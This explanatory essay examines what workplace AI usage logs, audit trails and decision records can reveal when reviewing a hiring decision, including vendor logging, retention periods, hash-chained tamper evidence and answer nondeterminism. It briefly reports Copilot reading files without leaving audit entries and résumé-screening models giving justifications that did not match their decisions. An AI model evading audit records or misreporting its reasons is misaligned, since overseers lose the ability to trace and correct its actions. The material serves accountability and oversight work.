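# What workplace AI usage logs can and cannot reveal for accountability

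## What accountability asks of a usage log

A workplace AI usage log is a record, usually automatic, of who used an AI tool, when, and sometimes what they typed and what the tool returned. Employers have kept logs of computer activity for decades, mostly to catch intruders and trace faults. Now that employees draft, summarise and screen with AI, employers could also use such logs to establish who was responsible for a decision that went wrong and how that person reached it.

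Suppose a recruiter at a warehouse company has 200 applications for a shift supervisor's job. The company's AI assistant summarizes each one in a paragraph. She goes through the summaries in a morning, shortlists twelve people and rejects the rest. Eight months later, one of the rejected applicants complains. He ran a night shift for six years, which is on page two of his CV, and he wants to know why nobody called him.

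The case is invented but ordinary. James Alan Miller, writing for the trade publisher TechTarget, describes recruiting tools that conduct interviews, score assessments and summarise the answers. A person still makes the final decision, often from material the software selected. By the time of the complaint, the recruiter has filled a dozen other jobs and does not remember the man. The company has to carry out an after-the-fact review, which examines how someone made a decision and who answers for it. What it can find depends largely on what its systems recorded and on the retention period, which is how long it must or may keep a record before deleting it.

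### Accountability as a relation

In everyday use, "accountability" is little more than a term of praise. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) compares the word in that sense to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defines it more narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify what it did. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

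Bovens's definition of accountability requires a forum and possible consequences. A company that publishes a page about its responsible use of AI is transparent, but there is no forum if no particular body examines the page. A manager who can ask questions but can do nothing about the answers receives information without holding anyone to account. Consequences need only be possible, and they can be formal, such as a fine or disciplinary measure, or informal, such as damaging publicity. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself; an ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave enforcement to others.

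Bovens wrote about European public institutions, and researchers on algorithms have since borrowed his model. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) use it in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* and stress that different forums need different information. The recruiter answers to her head of department, who wants to know whether she followed the company's procedure. The company may have to answer to a court, which needs facts that bear on liability. The applicant starts this process, though he may have no power to question anyone himself.

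Accountability depends on records because the actor has to explain a past action. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) list the elements of accountability as identifiable actors, ways to question them, possible consequences, and records that make actions and justifications traceable. It also matters when the record was made. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, points out that reasons written down later may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell them from a rationalisation. American courts require government agencies to defend a decision on the grounds they gave when they made it. That rule may not apply to a private recruiter, but a justification she writes after a complaint arrives is just as hard to tell from a rationalisation.

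### Logs, trails, decision records and disclosures

The recruiter's usage log might hold her account name, the name of the assistant and the time, 10:14 on 3 March. Some logs would also hold the text of the application and the summary. Such a log is close to what security specialists call an *audit log*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines as a chronological record of system activities.

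An audit trail is a more demanding kind of record: it is time-ordered, protected against unnoticed change, and should let a reviewer reconstruct events. Requirements vary by field. The Society of American Archivists' *audit trail* entry describes information that tracks a transaction from beginning to end, so that someone can check it against policies and standards. The standard is higher in clinical trials, where the guideline quoted in ACRP's *Audit Trail*, a glossary entry from an association of clinical research professionals, requires a record of who changed the data, when and, where applicable, why. For the recruiter, an audit trail would list in order the application's arrival, the summary, her viewing of it and the rejection, and nobody in her department could alter the sequence without leaving a trace.

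The log might still contain no reasons. Those belong in a decision record, a document that links one decision to the AI output used, the person who decided and the reasons given. Brandes uses the term only for matters that were still open when someone decided them. If the law required a licence and the applicant had none, there was nothing to weigh, so an event log is enough. Choosing twelve people out of 200 requires judgement, so a decision record in Brandes's sense would include the criterion the recruiter applied, the material she considered, what the rejection does not establish (for example, that the man is unfit for other supervisory work) and where he can challenge it.

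A disclosure is a statement to a client, court, patient, manager or the public that AI was used in a piece of work. On a company's careers page, it might read "we use AI tools to help us review applications". A rejected applicant can learn from this that AI may have played a part in his rejection, but not what happened to a particular part of his CV, such as page two.

All of this assumes that the recruiter used the company's assistant. If she pasted the applications into a chatbot on her private account, that was shadow AI, which is AI that employees use for work without the employer's approval or knowledge. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) quotes a definition by Silic and colleagues that emphasizes approval: "the unsanctioned use of AI systems outside approved governance frameworks". Undisclosed use is AI use, approved or not, that the person who receives or judges the work is not told about.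 A recruiter who uses the company's assistant without telling applicants is engaged in undisclosed use but not in shadow AI.

With shadow AI, the company's log for that morning is empty, which is easy to mistake for a sign that nobody used AI. David Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in September 2026 that security teams "should not assume they are seeing the full picture", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*.

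### Five questions and their evidence

A reviewer who takes up the applicant's complaint has five things to find out:

1. Was AI used?
2. What went in and came out?
3. What did the person do with it?
4. Did it change the decision?
5. Was the decision justified?

A sign-in entry, an invoice line or a network record may be enough to show that AI was used, provided the reviewer can tie it to this piece of work. The main difficulty is showing that AI was not used. Shadow AI leaves no entry in the employer's records, and Miller notes that AI is increasingly built into software the organisation has already approved. A summary can appear in the recruiter's applicant database without her opening anything she would call an AI tool.

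A reviewer can't tell from a timestamp what went into the tool or what came out. The reviewer needs the application as the tool received it, the instruction that went with it, and the summary as the recruiter saw it that morning. The reviewer can then tell whether the fault lay in the input, because a file converter dropped page two, or in the summary, because the tool received the whole CV but left out the six years of night shifts.

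Other systems will often hold the evidence of what the recruiter did with the summary, such as whether she opened the CV, corrected the summary, or moved up anyone the assistant had described without enthusiasm. It also matters what she was in a position to do. Janssen (2026) observes in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a bare log of an automated system's actions shows that an action went through, but not whether a person had the authority and the time to stop it. If the recruiter's morning lasted four hours, she had an average of 72 seconds for each applicant.

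A log of events cannot show whether the summary changed her decision, because that depends on what she would have decided without it. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own design, which establishes the order of events but not causation. The most useful evidence would be a judgement she wrote down before she saw the summary. Without one, a reviewer might compare her decisions on similar applicants with and without AI. The reviewer could look for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong.

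To answer the last question, the reviewer has to look beyond the AI tool to the job, the criteria, the man's actual experience and the other candidates. The answer can differ from the answers to all the other questions. Even if the summary left out his six years of experience, the rejection may have been right because he could not work the advertised hours. A recruiter who never used AI can also reject someone for a bad reason. Brandes therefore separates the quality of a record from the merits of the decision, since a true and complete record of a wrong decision allows a reviewer to find the error. Some forums do not consider the merits at all. Cobbe and colleagues note that English courts reviewing public bodies generally ask whether the process was correct, not whether the outcome was.

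The pieces of evidence also have to be linked. Janssen proposes a test for yes-or-no findings about particular events. A record can support such a finding only if it classifies the events in legally relevant terms and records the relation between them that the finding depends on. Janssen's examples involve autonomous AI agents, but the same point applies to workplace assistants. Suppose one system records a request to the assistant at 10:14 and another records a rejection at 10:31. Unless something links the request to the rejected applicant, the reviewer knows only that the two events happened close together. Even a provably unaltered log can lack that link. Janssen supports the test with worked cases and presents it only as a necessary condition. A trial with three expert panels was planned but had no results when Janssen's report appeared.

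### Logs made for other purposes

An employer's existing logs may well have been designed with other concerns in mind. The audit-trail chapter of NIST's 1990s handbook *An Introduction to Computer Security* lists four aims for audit trails, which are individual accountability, reconstruction of events, detection of intruders and analysis of problems. An event record should generally include the time, the user, the command and the result. In one example, a personnel office's audit trail reveals that an employee prints far more records than the average user, which could mean that the employee is selling personal data.

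A security log is good for detecting unauthorized access or a suspicious amount of authorized access. The recruiter was allowed to open the job applications and use the assistant, and she did both a normal amount. The log would confirm that she used AI on 3 March but contain nothing about the summary or her reasons. The handbook does allow for more detailed recording, including "before" and "after" versions of a changed record, where a software application is sensitive enough to justify it.

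Billing data contains even less detail. AI providers commonly measure use in tokens, which are short fragments of text, and an invoice can show how many tokens the recruiter's department used in March.

Some employers have turned the same count into a measure of productivity. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a Meta employee built a leaderboard ranking about 85,000 workers by tokens consumed. In thirty days the total passed 60 trillion tokens, or roughly 700 million per worker. Amazon also had a leaderboard, and staff there reportedly ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb it. The companies soon dropped the internal tracking, according to Fortune (2026). These counts established that people had used AI, but could not distinguish a summary that lost someone a job interview from a bot an employee ran to climb a leaderboard.

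*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how common such motives are. It reports a survey of 100 practitioners who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Asked why their organisations keep records of those systems, 74% chose monitoring or improving performance, 65% chose checking that the system works correctly or finding faults, and 51% chose verifying appropriate use. The respondents came from an online panel, most had no more than five years' experience, and the survey covered algorithmic systems in general, not only office assistants.

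### Two expectations

Cobbe and colleagues are optimistic that decisions involving machine learning can be reviewed if organisations keep suitable records at every stage, from commissioning a system to investigating its results. Human decision-making is opaque too, they argue, and administrative law has found ways to review it by examining the process instead of people's thoughts, even where lives depended on the outcome. A reviewer of the warehouse company would look at why it bought the assistant, what the assistant received and returned, and how far the recruiter relied on it, without having to understand the model. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) expresses more concern about the model.

 

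It argues that any reasons an AI system has are in patterns of internal activity that people cannot yet interpret, so government by AI needs a new form of record and technical investment in auditing.

Some evidence suggests that record-keeping helps. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 58 of the 100 respondents agreed that it had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 called the changes positive. One wrote that employees "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant". A recruiter who knows that someone may read her reasons has a motive to make sure she has them. And if the assistant's summaries regularly leave out whatever is on page two, only a company that kept them can discover the problem and go back to the other applicants.

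Sceptics expect organisations to produce records that provide no insight. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a visible record can replace responsibility when no forum can question the organisation that made it. The paper also argues that more logging is not always better, because detailed traces expose workers and customers. Cobbe and colleagues share some of these concerns, noting that indiscriminate recording can obscure important information and that an incomplete record can lead a reviewer to blame the wrong party.

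Among the same 100 respondents, 23 said that employees had pushed back against record-keeping or tried to evade it, and one described people who altered data in bulk to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. Brandes tested an automatic check of a decision record's format and found that it accepted an artificial record whose claim, rule, scope, limits and route of challenge were all empty. Brandes also examined 25 real statements, each from a different online platform, explaining restrictions on content or accounts, as European law requires. Of these, 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes checked.

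The two sides disagree mainly about who will read a company's records, and less about what it can record. The hopeful case depends on a forum with the authority to demand the recruiter's file and the time to study it. The sceptics doubt that such a forum will often exist. They also expect that a recruiter who must tick "I have checked this summary against the CV" will tick it routinely without checking.

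## What is recorded when an employee uses AI

Suppose a reviewer does have the authority to demand the recruiter's file. The records the company can hand over depend on which assistant she used, which window she used it in, and how an administrator set it up long before the complaint.

### One request, step by step

At 10:14 on 3 March the recruiter signs in, attaches the man's job application and asks for a one-paragraph summary. The sign-in records her account, the time and the app she was using, which are the most dependable fields. Even with these, a reviewer can miss events months later. If an administrator changes a user's address, a search no longer returns events under the old one, according to Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events*. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration*, a guide for companies that use the Claude assistant, recommends searching by an identifier that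 stays the same when a name or address changes.

The next thing to log is the prompt, which is the text she typed and the file she attached. A log can hold the words of each message or only a number for it. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects*, claude.ai keeps some Word, PowerPoint and PDF files only as extracted text. A reviewer who still has the original CV could compare it with that text to see whether page two was lost when she attached the file.

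Before the prompt reaches the model, the software usually adds instructions, called a system prompt, that the recruiter never sees. A recruiting assistant's system prompt might limit each summary to 80 words, which alone could explain the missing six years of night shifts. These instructions can be hard to recover. In transcripts of Claude sessions on an employee's own computer, Anthropic replaces the system prompt with a marker message. Microsoft logs the name and version of a custom assistant built on its Copilot, so a reviewer has to find out that version's instructions separately. OpenAI's compliance records include the configuration of an organisation's custom versions of ChatGPT.

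The assistant may also search the company's files, for example when the recruiter asks how the man compares with the job description, and pass what it finds to the model. Microsoft records each file or email that Copilot accessed and whether Copilot read, created or modified it. Google writes an "item content accessed" event to its Drive log for each file that its assistant, Gemini, reads for a user (Google, 2024), and has announced a similar event for Gmail messages (Google, 2025). Such an entry shows that the assistant opened a document, but the assistant may not have used anything in it.

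The entry also points to a document that can change after Copilot uses it. If the personnel department rewrote the job description in May, a reviewer who opens it in November reads the wrong text. Microsoft lets a company preserve the version that Copilot referred to, but only if an administrator has already created a retention label for that purpose.

Then the model generates the summary. Microsoft logs the model's name, version and publisher, and Anthropic's sample chat record also names the model. Neither record includes the settings that control how much the wording varies between runs. Some models also generate working notes before they answer, and Anthropic leaves these "thinking blocks" out of its transcripts. The record can include the full answer and the time the model finished it.

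Anthropic's activity log has an event for viewing a chat, but a "viewed" entry is weak evidence that the recruiter read the paragraph to the end. The company warns that these events depend on how each app loads its pages, and a busy period of chatting may produce none.

What she does next happens mostly in other software. She might copy a sentence into the applicant database before she clicks "reject", and the database can log her account, the click and the time. The fields that Microsoft and Google list for their assistants don't include the decision an answer was used for. To record that decision, the company would have to add a step to its hiring software. TechTarget recommends that the decision record also cover what the person reviewing the AI's output saw, accepted, edited or rejected.

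### Which products keep the words

Microsoft, Google and Anthropic each keep two records of a conversation. An event log holds metadata, such as the time and the user's name, and a separate store holds the conversation's text.

Microsoft describes its audit log as capturing prompts and responses, but the published field list has only a number for each message and a flag that separates prompts from responses. According to *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a post on the company's security blog, the prompts are in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox. Investigators retrieve them with eDiscovery software, which searches and exports records for legal cases. A manager who looks only at the audit entry for 10:14 would find a long number instead of the recruiter's question.

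Google's event log is more specific about the kind of task. *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events* lists more than a hundred actions, including "summarize_file", "proofread" and "match_writing_style", but has no field for the prompt or the answer. If the recruiter used the standalone Gemini app, administrators can find the conversation in Vault, Google's archive for legal searches. Google (2025) introduced searching and exporting these conversations in Vault, and Google (2026) added retention rules and litigation holds, which stop deletion while a legal dispute is open. If she used the Gemini panel beside a document, administrators may not be able to find the conversation in Vault, because Google (2026) launched conversation history for that panel without Vault support, which it promised to add later.

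Anthropic's activity log covers events such as sign-ins, new chats and uploads. According to Anthropic, an exported copy includes a chat's identifier but not its title or text. To read the conversations, a company needs a separate key with permission to read user data. OpenAI's compliance service for business and education customers provides conversations with timestamps and uploaded files. Entries can be added to its log but not altered.

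| Product | How long the event log lasts | Where the words are |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 180 days by default | The user's mailbox, for a period the employer can set |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 30 days, unless the employer downloads it | The compliance log itself |
| Claude Enterprise | Six years | The chat store, indefinitely by default, unless the user deletes the chat |
| Gemini in Google Workspace | Up to 180 days | Vault for the Gemini app; conversation history for the side panel |

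The complaint arrives eight months, or about 245 days, after the recruiter's morning. Google's audit entries have expired by then, and so have Microsoft's under its default retention period, though a company's licence and settings can change that period. OpenAI advises customers who need more than 30 days of logs to download them continuously. Only Anthropic's event log would still include events from March without any special arrangement, and only if the company had switched the service on by then, because Anthropic does not add earlier events afterwards.

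A Microsoft customer could have a conversation but not its audit entry, because the mailbox copy follows its own retention policy. That copy may make up for some of the missing information. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) found that the mailbox copies it examined also listed the files Copilot had consulted.

The recruiter may be able to delete the evidence herself. When a user deletes a chat in claude.ai, the company can still see that the chat existed and when she deleted it, but not its name or content. An employer that wants to avoid losing this evidence has to export copies regularly. With Google's Gemini app, by contrast, Vault's rules and holds override what users do, according to Google's *Retain Gemini app messages with Vault*.

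Employers can also choose to keep less. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom assistants, administrators can disable the audit logs and prevent message text from being stored. Where the text is kept, usually fewer people can see it than can see the event log. Microsoft's monitoring tool, for example, shows prompts and responses only to members of a particular role group. Anthropic and OpenAI log requests for compliance data, so a reviewer's search is also recorded.

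All these services cover assistants that an AI company sells directly to offices. The warehouse company may instead have bought recruiting software whose maker sends each CV to a model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* says that its compliance service does not supply prompts or answers from such programs. Enkrypt AI, which sells monitoring for ChatGPT, says its own product has the same limit for software built on OpenAI's API. The employer then depends on the records that the recruiting software's maker decided to keep.

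### A file read without an entry

Even a log that is switched on and within its retention period can be incomplete. In August 2025 Zack Korman, a security researcher, disclosed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could open and summarise a file without creating the expected audit entry for it. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it on 17 August, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. Microsoft reportedly chose not to notify customers or assign the flaw a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws.

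Microsoft reasoned that customers did not need to do anything, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures*. Korman objected that businesses should know their logs might be incomplete. Microsoft's reasoning makes sense for an ordinary software fault, which ends once it is repaired, but this repair did not restore log entries that were already missing. A company that relies on records from before 17 August 2025 therefore cannot treat the absence of a file name as proof that Copilot did not access the file.

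The repair seems to have worked, though this is based on one administrator's test on one system. Office 365 IT Pros asked Copilot to summarise a document about the flaw, and the new audit record listed the files Copilot had reviewed.

Microsoft also did not log some changes administrators made to assistants in Copilot Studio for about four weeks from late August 2025, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026). Microsoft restored the entries by 5 October, but in March 2026 Datadog reported that two of the four affected event types were unreliable again. If someone changed the recruiting assistant during such a period, the company might be unable to establish who did it or when.

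### Recording the choices behind the tool

A change of that kind, made months earlier by someone the recruiter has never met, may be the cause of a bad summary. Ojewale and colleagues designed their audit trail mainly to record such changes. In one of their invented cases, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank needs to know which version of the chatbot was running, which instructions were in force and who had approved them. They argue that this information is often scattered across configuration files, development tools and email threads.

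An AI system's audit trail can begin with the training data, if the organisation trains its own model, or with the choice of an existing one. It can then cover adaptation, testing, deployment and daily use. Software generates most of the entries. Some mark the start of extra training, the completion of a deployment, or a change to the running configuration, such as a new prompt template. During use, entries can record requests and responses, triggered safety filters, and incidents that somebody opened or resolved.

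People write the remaining entries, which are the most original part of the design. An *approval* authorises something, such as a wider rollout. A *waiver* permits a departure from the usual controls for a limited time or purpose. An *attestation* is a statement, for example that testing is complete. Each entry records the person responsible, the reason, the systems it applies to, any conditions, and the supporting documents. These entries go into the same sequence as the technical ones, so a reviewer can see whether an assistant went live before anyone approved it.

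If the warehouse company had kept such a trail, it might show that the head of recruitment approved the assistant for supervisors' jobs in January, on condition that recruiters open every CV. It might also show that a project manager signed a waiver in February postponing the test on scanned documents until June. If the man's CV was a scan, that waiver could explain more about his rejection than everything the assistant logged on 3 March.

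The design has three layers: capture, store and use. In the capture layer, developers add small pieces of code to their existing tools, and each piece sends out an entry when something happens. Approvers fill in a short form. The store layer adds entries in order and links each one to the entry before it, so that later tampering can be detected. In the use layer, an auditor checks those links, filters the entries for one model or deployment, rebuilds the timeline and exports the relevant part. All entries share a small set of core fields, including the time, the actor, the type of event and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. An industry could add its own rules, such as requiring approval before any deployment.

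Ojewale and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a small open-source Python program. It implements a representative part of the design, and developers can attach it to common tools with little extra code. It does not encrypt the log or control who can read it. They report no trial in a working organisation, and they leave to future research how auditors would use such a trail and whether keeping one would change anyone's behaviour.

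They also acknowledge that a busy system could generate millions of entries, and that combining records from several connected systems requires further work. To protect privacy, they prefer metadata to raw text. An entry for a request might contain only a hash (a short code calculated from the text) and a pointer to a fuller log with stricter access. A reviewer could then see from the trail that a summary existed, but would need the fuller log to read it. They warn that employers should not use the existence of logs to justify surveillance of workers.

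A further limitation affects the recruiter's case. In another of their invented examples, an assistant drafts doctors' notes at a hospital, and they point out that investigators would need to know how often doctors accepted a draft with few changes. Yet none of the event types they name records an edit. They also ask that the trail link outputs to decisions, but the core fields include no identifier for an individual decision. An employer would have to add a record of edits and a decision identifier.

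### When an agent takes many steps

So far the recruiter has asked for a summary and made the decision herself, but an AI agent can carry out a series of steps in other software on its own. Suppose she tells an agent to "shortlist the twelve best applicants and send the others our standard reply." The agent opens 200 applications, moves twelve to the shortlist and sends 188 emails. Her one instruction produces 400 actions, and nobody considers the man's application separately.

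To understand those actions, a reviewer must be able to trace them to the instruction. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes records that group an agent's work into sessions. Each session and each message in it has an identifier. The transcript contains the user's prompts, the agent's responses, and its tool calls, which are the requests it makes to other software. Enkrypt AI lists similar coverage for ChatGPT, including the calls made by OpenAI's coding agent, the instructions given to custom agents, and the data that connected applications return.

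These transcripts are incomplete in ways that matter in a dispute. By default, Anthropic cuts the text of each tool call or result after 10,000 bytes, roughly 10,000 characters of English. If a long CV breaks off, a reviewer should request the longer version before concluding that the model never received the rest. For sessions on an employee's own computer, Anthropic says the transcript covers what the agent was asked and what it returned, "not what occurred on the device". Transcripts also omit the definitions of the agent's tools, so a reviewer may see that the agent sent an email but be unable to tell whether it also had a way to ask a person first.

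It can be unclear whom the log should name. Google's event log lists the user's email address as the actor, even for actions that Gemini initiated. Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. When it runs a scheduled task in the cloud, Anthropic attributes the run to the agent and separately identifies the person who started it. If the recruiter had scheduled a nightly screening, the record of a 2 a.m. run would contain both identifiers but not the task's name or schedule.

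Many companies would have the agent pause for approval before it sends anything. TechTarget notes that such a checkpoint helps only if reviewers know what they are approving. If the recruiter sees the question "Send 188 replies?" and clicks yes, the log shows a human approval with a name and a time. That click covers all 188 people, and its record contains nothing about the man with six years of night shifts. Approving each applicant separately would give a reviewer more to examine, but it would also use up much of the time the agent was meant to save.

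### Log fields and the five questions

In the table, "partly" means the field helps only when combined with other evidence, and a dash means it contributes little or nothing.

| Log field | Was AI used? | What went in and came out? | What did the person do with it? | Did it change the decision? | Was the decision justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account, time and application | Yes | – | – | – | – |
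| Prompt and attached files | Yes | Yes, the input | Partly: what she asked for | – | – |
| System prompt | – | Yes, the hidden input | – | – | Partly: whether the instructions were proper |
| Documents the assistant opened | Yes | Partly: needs the version of that day | – | – | Partly |
| Model version and settings | Yes | Partly | – | – | – |
| Text of the answer | Yes | Yes, the output | – | Partly: needs the decision for comparison | Partly: needs the CV for comparison |
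| An agent's tool calls and results | Yes | Yes | Partly: what she delegated | Partly: strongest where the agent acted alone | – |
| Edits to the answer | – | – | Yes | Partly | – |
| Approval of the final decision | – | – | Yes, but not how carefully | – | – |
| Reasons written at the time | – | – | Partly | Partly | Partly: needs the facts of the case |
| Approvals and waivers for the tool | – | – | – | – | Partly: whether this use was authorised |

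## Whether the record can be trusted and the answer reproduced

A log field is useful to a reviewer only if it still holds what the software wrote on 3 March. The rejected applicant has some reason to doubt that, because the company he is complaining about also keeps the log. A reviewer can check the entries for signs of tampering and give the assistant the same CV again to see whether it returns the same summary. Tampering is fairly easy to detect if the company prepared for it, but getting the same summary again is much harder and often impossible.

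### A chain of three entries

The usual protection against unnoticed changes is a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The code is easy to calculate, but nobody can feasibly find two different texts that have the same one. The logging software gives each entry a code calculated from the previous code and the entry's own text:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is an entry, hᵢ is its code, and ‖ means "followed by". The first entry has no predecessor, so the software starts from a fixed value. Ojewale and colleagues use the word "GENESIS".

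Suppose the log has three entries about the man. The table uses made-up four-character codes; a real code from SHA-256, a common hash function, has 64 characters.

| Entry | Code on 3 March | Code after someone edits entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistant receives the CV | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Assistant returns the summary | b940 | 08d3 |
| 3. Recruiter rejects the application | 52fa | e61b |

After the complaint, a manager edits entry 2 so that the summary mentions six years of night shifts. A checking program recalculates the codes, gets 08d3 where the log has b940, and reports a mismatch at entry 2. When the manager replaces b940 with 08d3, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because the software calculated that entry's code, 52fa, from b940. He replaces 52fa with e61b, and the whole log passes the check. The function is public and the chain contains no secret, so anyone who can overwrite the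 whole log can rebuild the chain.

To prevent this, the company has to give a code to someone it does not control before any dispute begins. If it sent 52fa to an outside auditor on the evening of 3 March, the rebuilt chain would end in a code that doesn't match the auditor's. One code is enough because it depends on every earlier entry. The auditor learns nothing about the applicants from it.

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, developed these ideas for people such as inventors, who may need to prove when they wrote something down. Their model was the laboratory notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages that a notary stamps. They proposed a service that links each customer's certificate to earlier ones, so that a suspicious challenger can ask other customers for theirs. The service could still cheat by preparing a fake chain so long that the challenger gives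 up checking. Printing the current hash in a newspaper makes the record harder to fake. The company Surety has used this method since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) includes photographs of Haber with the hash in the New York Times.

Cloud companies offer something similar. CloudTrail, Amazon's log of activity in its customers' cloud accounts, produces a digest file every hour. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, each digest contains the hashes of the last hour's log files and the signature of the previous digest. These digests would protect the applicant against the warehouse company, but not against Amazon if Amazon were a party to the dispute.

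Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested how much external anchoring, or storing hashes outside the log, helps detect tampering. They tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 agent actions at ten different places. A plain hash chain detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because each entry in their design stores only the hash of the previous one, and nothing followed the last. Hashing the entries again in batches caught those changes. Neither method detected a fork, which is a second, internally consistent version of events. Only comparison with the externally stored hashes detected forks, in all ten cases.

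They recorded the hashes on a public blockchain. They estimate that 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Many employers would not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and a time-stamping firm may be cheaper and simpler if both sides trust it in advance.

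The protection starts only when the code leaves the company. If the company sends a code every night, someone can rewrite the 10:14 entry until that night's code goes out. An operator can also delay sending the code, and no one will notice unless an outsider is watching for delays. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* therefore relies on auditors who repeatedly ask the log's owner to prove that old entries are still there.

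### False entries and missing ones

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) claims only that such methods can show that an entry existed and has not been altered since. An entry that was false when the software wrote it remains false. If the recruiter ticked "I have checked this summary against the CV" without opening the CV, the chain still preserves her tick. An intact log can also preserve a misleading explanation from an AI system. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found that models screening résumés often gave justifications that did not match their decisions.

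A hash chain also covers only the events recorded in it. In 2025, Copilot opened files without creating audit entries, and a hash chain over those logs would have passed every check. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no broken link.

Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that cryptography can make the deletion of a log detectable but cannot prevent it. Prevention takes something like a write-once disk or a paper printout. Their design replaces the secret key after every entry and erases the old one, so an intruder who takes over the machine cannot forge earlier entries. The intruder can still control what the machine logs after the takeover.

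These limits matter less for the recruiter's reasons. Haber and Stornetta note that a time-stamp is evidence that nobody back-dated a document. If she wrote her reasons on 3 March and the company lodged a code covering them that night, nobody can say she made them up in November, though they might still not be her real reasons.

### Why the same prompt gives another answer

If the company still has the prompt and the CV but has lost the summary, running the prompt again may produce a different one. A language model writes one token at a time, calculating how likely every possible token is to come next. The software then usually picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. One summary might include "six years on nights" and another "extensive warehouse experience".

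A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software chooses each token. At zero, it always chooses the most likely one, which in theory makes the answer repeatable. That option isn't always available; *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) notes that GPT-5-mini does not accept a custom temperature.

Even at a temperature of zero, the same prompt can produce different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which its chips add numbers. The recruiter's summary therefore depended very slightly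 on how busy the server was at 10:14. Usually that makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that choice.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, in Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

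The number of different answers exaggerates how much they disagreed, at least at that point. An 80-word summary is only about 100 tokens long and might have ended before the first difference. This was a single prompt, but *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for 350 requests run through a smaller model, first one at a time and then on a busy server. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, then quickly drifted apart after the first difference.

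Repeating a prompt can change the substance of an answer as well as its wording. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* had models repeat the same data analysis and found that results could vary even at temperature zero. In one configuration of GPT-5-mini at its default temperature, only 33 of 40 attempts produced a valid statistical result.

The measurements closest to the recruiter's case come from Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*. They constructed résumés for real job postings and screened 191 borderline applications three times each. When a single model call judged each application, the outcome varied between runs for two applicants with GPT-5.5 and five with Claude Opus 4.7. These numbers are low partly because the models rejected nearly every borderline applicant. With a lower pass mark, they rose to 15 and 14. When an agent for the employer and an agent for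 the applicant exchanged messages before a decision, the outcome varied for 28 applicants (15%) with GPT-5.5 and 21 with Claude Opus 4.7.

Even applicants who passed all three runs sometimes failed when rerun. Gao and Jiang reran 71 such cases from the one-call procedure three more times, using the lower pass mark, and 11 failed at least once. If the warehouse company's assistant also scored applicants, a reviewer who reran the man's application in November and saw it pass would learn little about whether the March result was a mistake.

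### The price of identical answers

Server operators can remove the variation caused by batching. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the rewritten calculations increased the time to produce 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42.

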